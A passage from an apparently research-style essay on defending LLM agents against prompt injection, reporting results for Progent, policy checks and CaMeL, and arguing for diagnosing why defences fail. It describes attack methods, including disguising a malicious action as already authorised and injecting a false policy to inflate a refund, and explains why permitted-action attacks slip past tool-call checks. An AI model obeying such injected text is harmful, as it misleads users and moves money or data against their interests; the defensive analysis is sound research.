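| The user's own input is trustworthy | The user pastes in text that an attacker wrote |
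| Labels correctly record where data came from | Somebody forgets a label and the system treats the data as trusted |
| The policy permits only what the task needs | A language model writes the policy and an attacker influences it |
| Harm requires a forbidden action | The agent gives the user a misleading summary |

Restrictions on how untrusted text can affect an agent's actions are easier to check than a claim about how a model will react to any possible text, but they prevent some useful work. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar, the agent's action has to depend on untrusted text. Current systems ask the user to approve such actions, and users who see many requests may stop reading them.

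Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. Their adaptive attack targeted the language model that updates Progent's policy. The attack presented the malicious action as a necessary and already authorised step.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
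| User tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut the attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. But the agent completed far fewer tasks, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

The adaptive result is weak evidence because the attack may have been poor. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten template instead of an automated search, and they suspect that the disguise made the agent less likely to obey the injection. They also didn't run the adaptive attack on the undefended agent as a positive control. If it had succeeded there about 26% of the time, the 2.6% would count in Progent's favour.

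### What a better policy can fix

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) ran 33 attack variants against four versions of a defence to measure how much depends on the quality of its check. A list of permitted tools let through 27, a simple check of the inputs the agent passes to each tool let through 18, and a more careful check let through six. The strictest version, which grants only the permissions that the current task needs, let through one. All four rest on the same idea, so most of the weaker versions' failures were faults in the algorithm.

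They also tested two real models with fixed attacks. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases, but the strictest check let only 1.3% and 7.7% of the attacks succeed. In a simulation where the model always obeyed the attacker, that check stopped every severe action. The remaining attacks used permitted actions, such as putting a malicious link in an email the agent was supposed to send. Stricter checks on the form of an action can't stop these, for the same reason that a better map of permitted jumps couldn't protect the file-sharing client smbclient.

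Such attacks are common when people look for them. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with the user's task instead of replacing it. In one, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites a false policy that would raise it to $1,074.99. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time. A defence that checks tool calls against a policy lowered this only to 15.4%, because the agent is supposed to make calls such as paying a refund.

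The fault differs across the 90 cases. In 52 of them, the harm lies in a definite field, such as an amount or a level of access. A better policy could require the amount to come from the order record, and Zhang, Bertran and colleagues wrote such rules by hand for their tests of CaMeL. In the other 38, the harm lies in free text, such as the body of an email. A rule about where an amount comes from doesn't help there, so these cases are evidence against the assumption that harm requires a forbidden action.

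The same attacks may be a problem for RETA. Its tests used injected tasks that differed from the user's, but an inflated refund fits a request to settle a dispute, so a model that checks only whether its action fits the task could approve it.

### Does a deployer need the diagnosis?

A company choosing a defence could object that it doesn't need a diagnosis. It needs to know how often attacks get through and what the defence costs, and a good adaptive test measures both. Diagnosis takes expert time, and the result may be of little use to anyone else. Carlini wrote that when a simple gradient attack breaks a defence, there are "few generalizable lessons other than that one particular idea does not work".

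The objection is largely right when a company is choosing between two finished products today. The warning added to Gemini's prompt was worth having whether or not anyone could explain why its position there mattered so much. But defences and attacks both change after every break. The company then has to decide whether to wait for the next version or switch to a different kind of defence, and the old version's attack success rate is of little help in that decision.

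The worked example of a single break shows how much a diagnosis can add. The team there gave its assumption a 0.7 chance of being true and its algorithm a 0.6 chance of being sound. Suppose that after the break it builds a new algorithm on the same assumption, again with a 0.6 chance of being sound. If $b$ is the current probability that the assumption is true, the chance that the new version withstands a determined attacker is

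$$0.59\,b + 0.05\,(1-b).$$

Without a diagnosis, $b$ is 0.50 and the chance is 32%. If an audit finds a fault in the old algorithm, $b$ returns to 0.70 and the chance rises to 43%. If the audit clears the old algorithm, $b$ falls to 0.11 and the chance falls to 11%. The old version's attack success rate is the same in all three cases.

Deployers of the honeypot defence faced this choice in 2020. Judged by attack success alone, the amended version looked like progress, but anyone who noticed that it kept the false assumption would have had good reason to expect the 2021 result. That is easy to say afterwards, and a diagnosis earns more trust if its author makes the prediction before the test. Researchers can still test a prediction based on the diagnosis of the tool-policy defence. Stricter rules about where amounts and recipients come from should stop many of the attacks in the 52 cases with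 definite fields, and hardly any in the 38 with free text.
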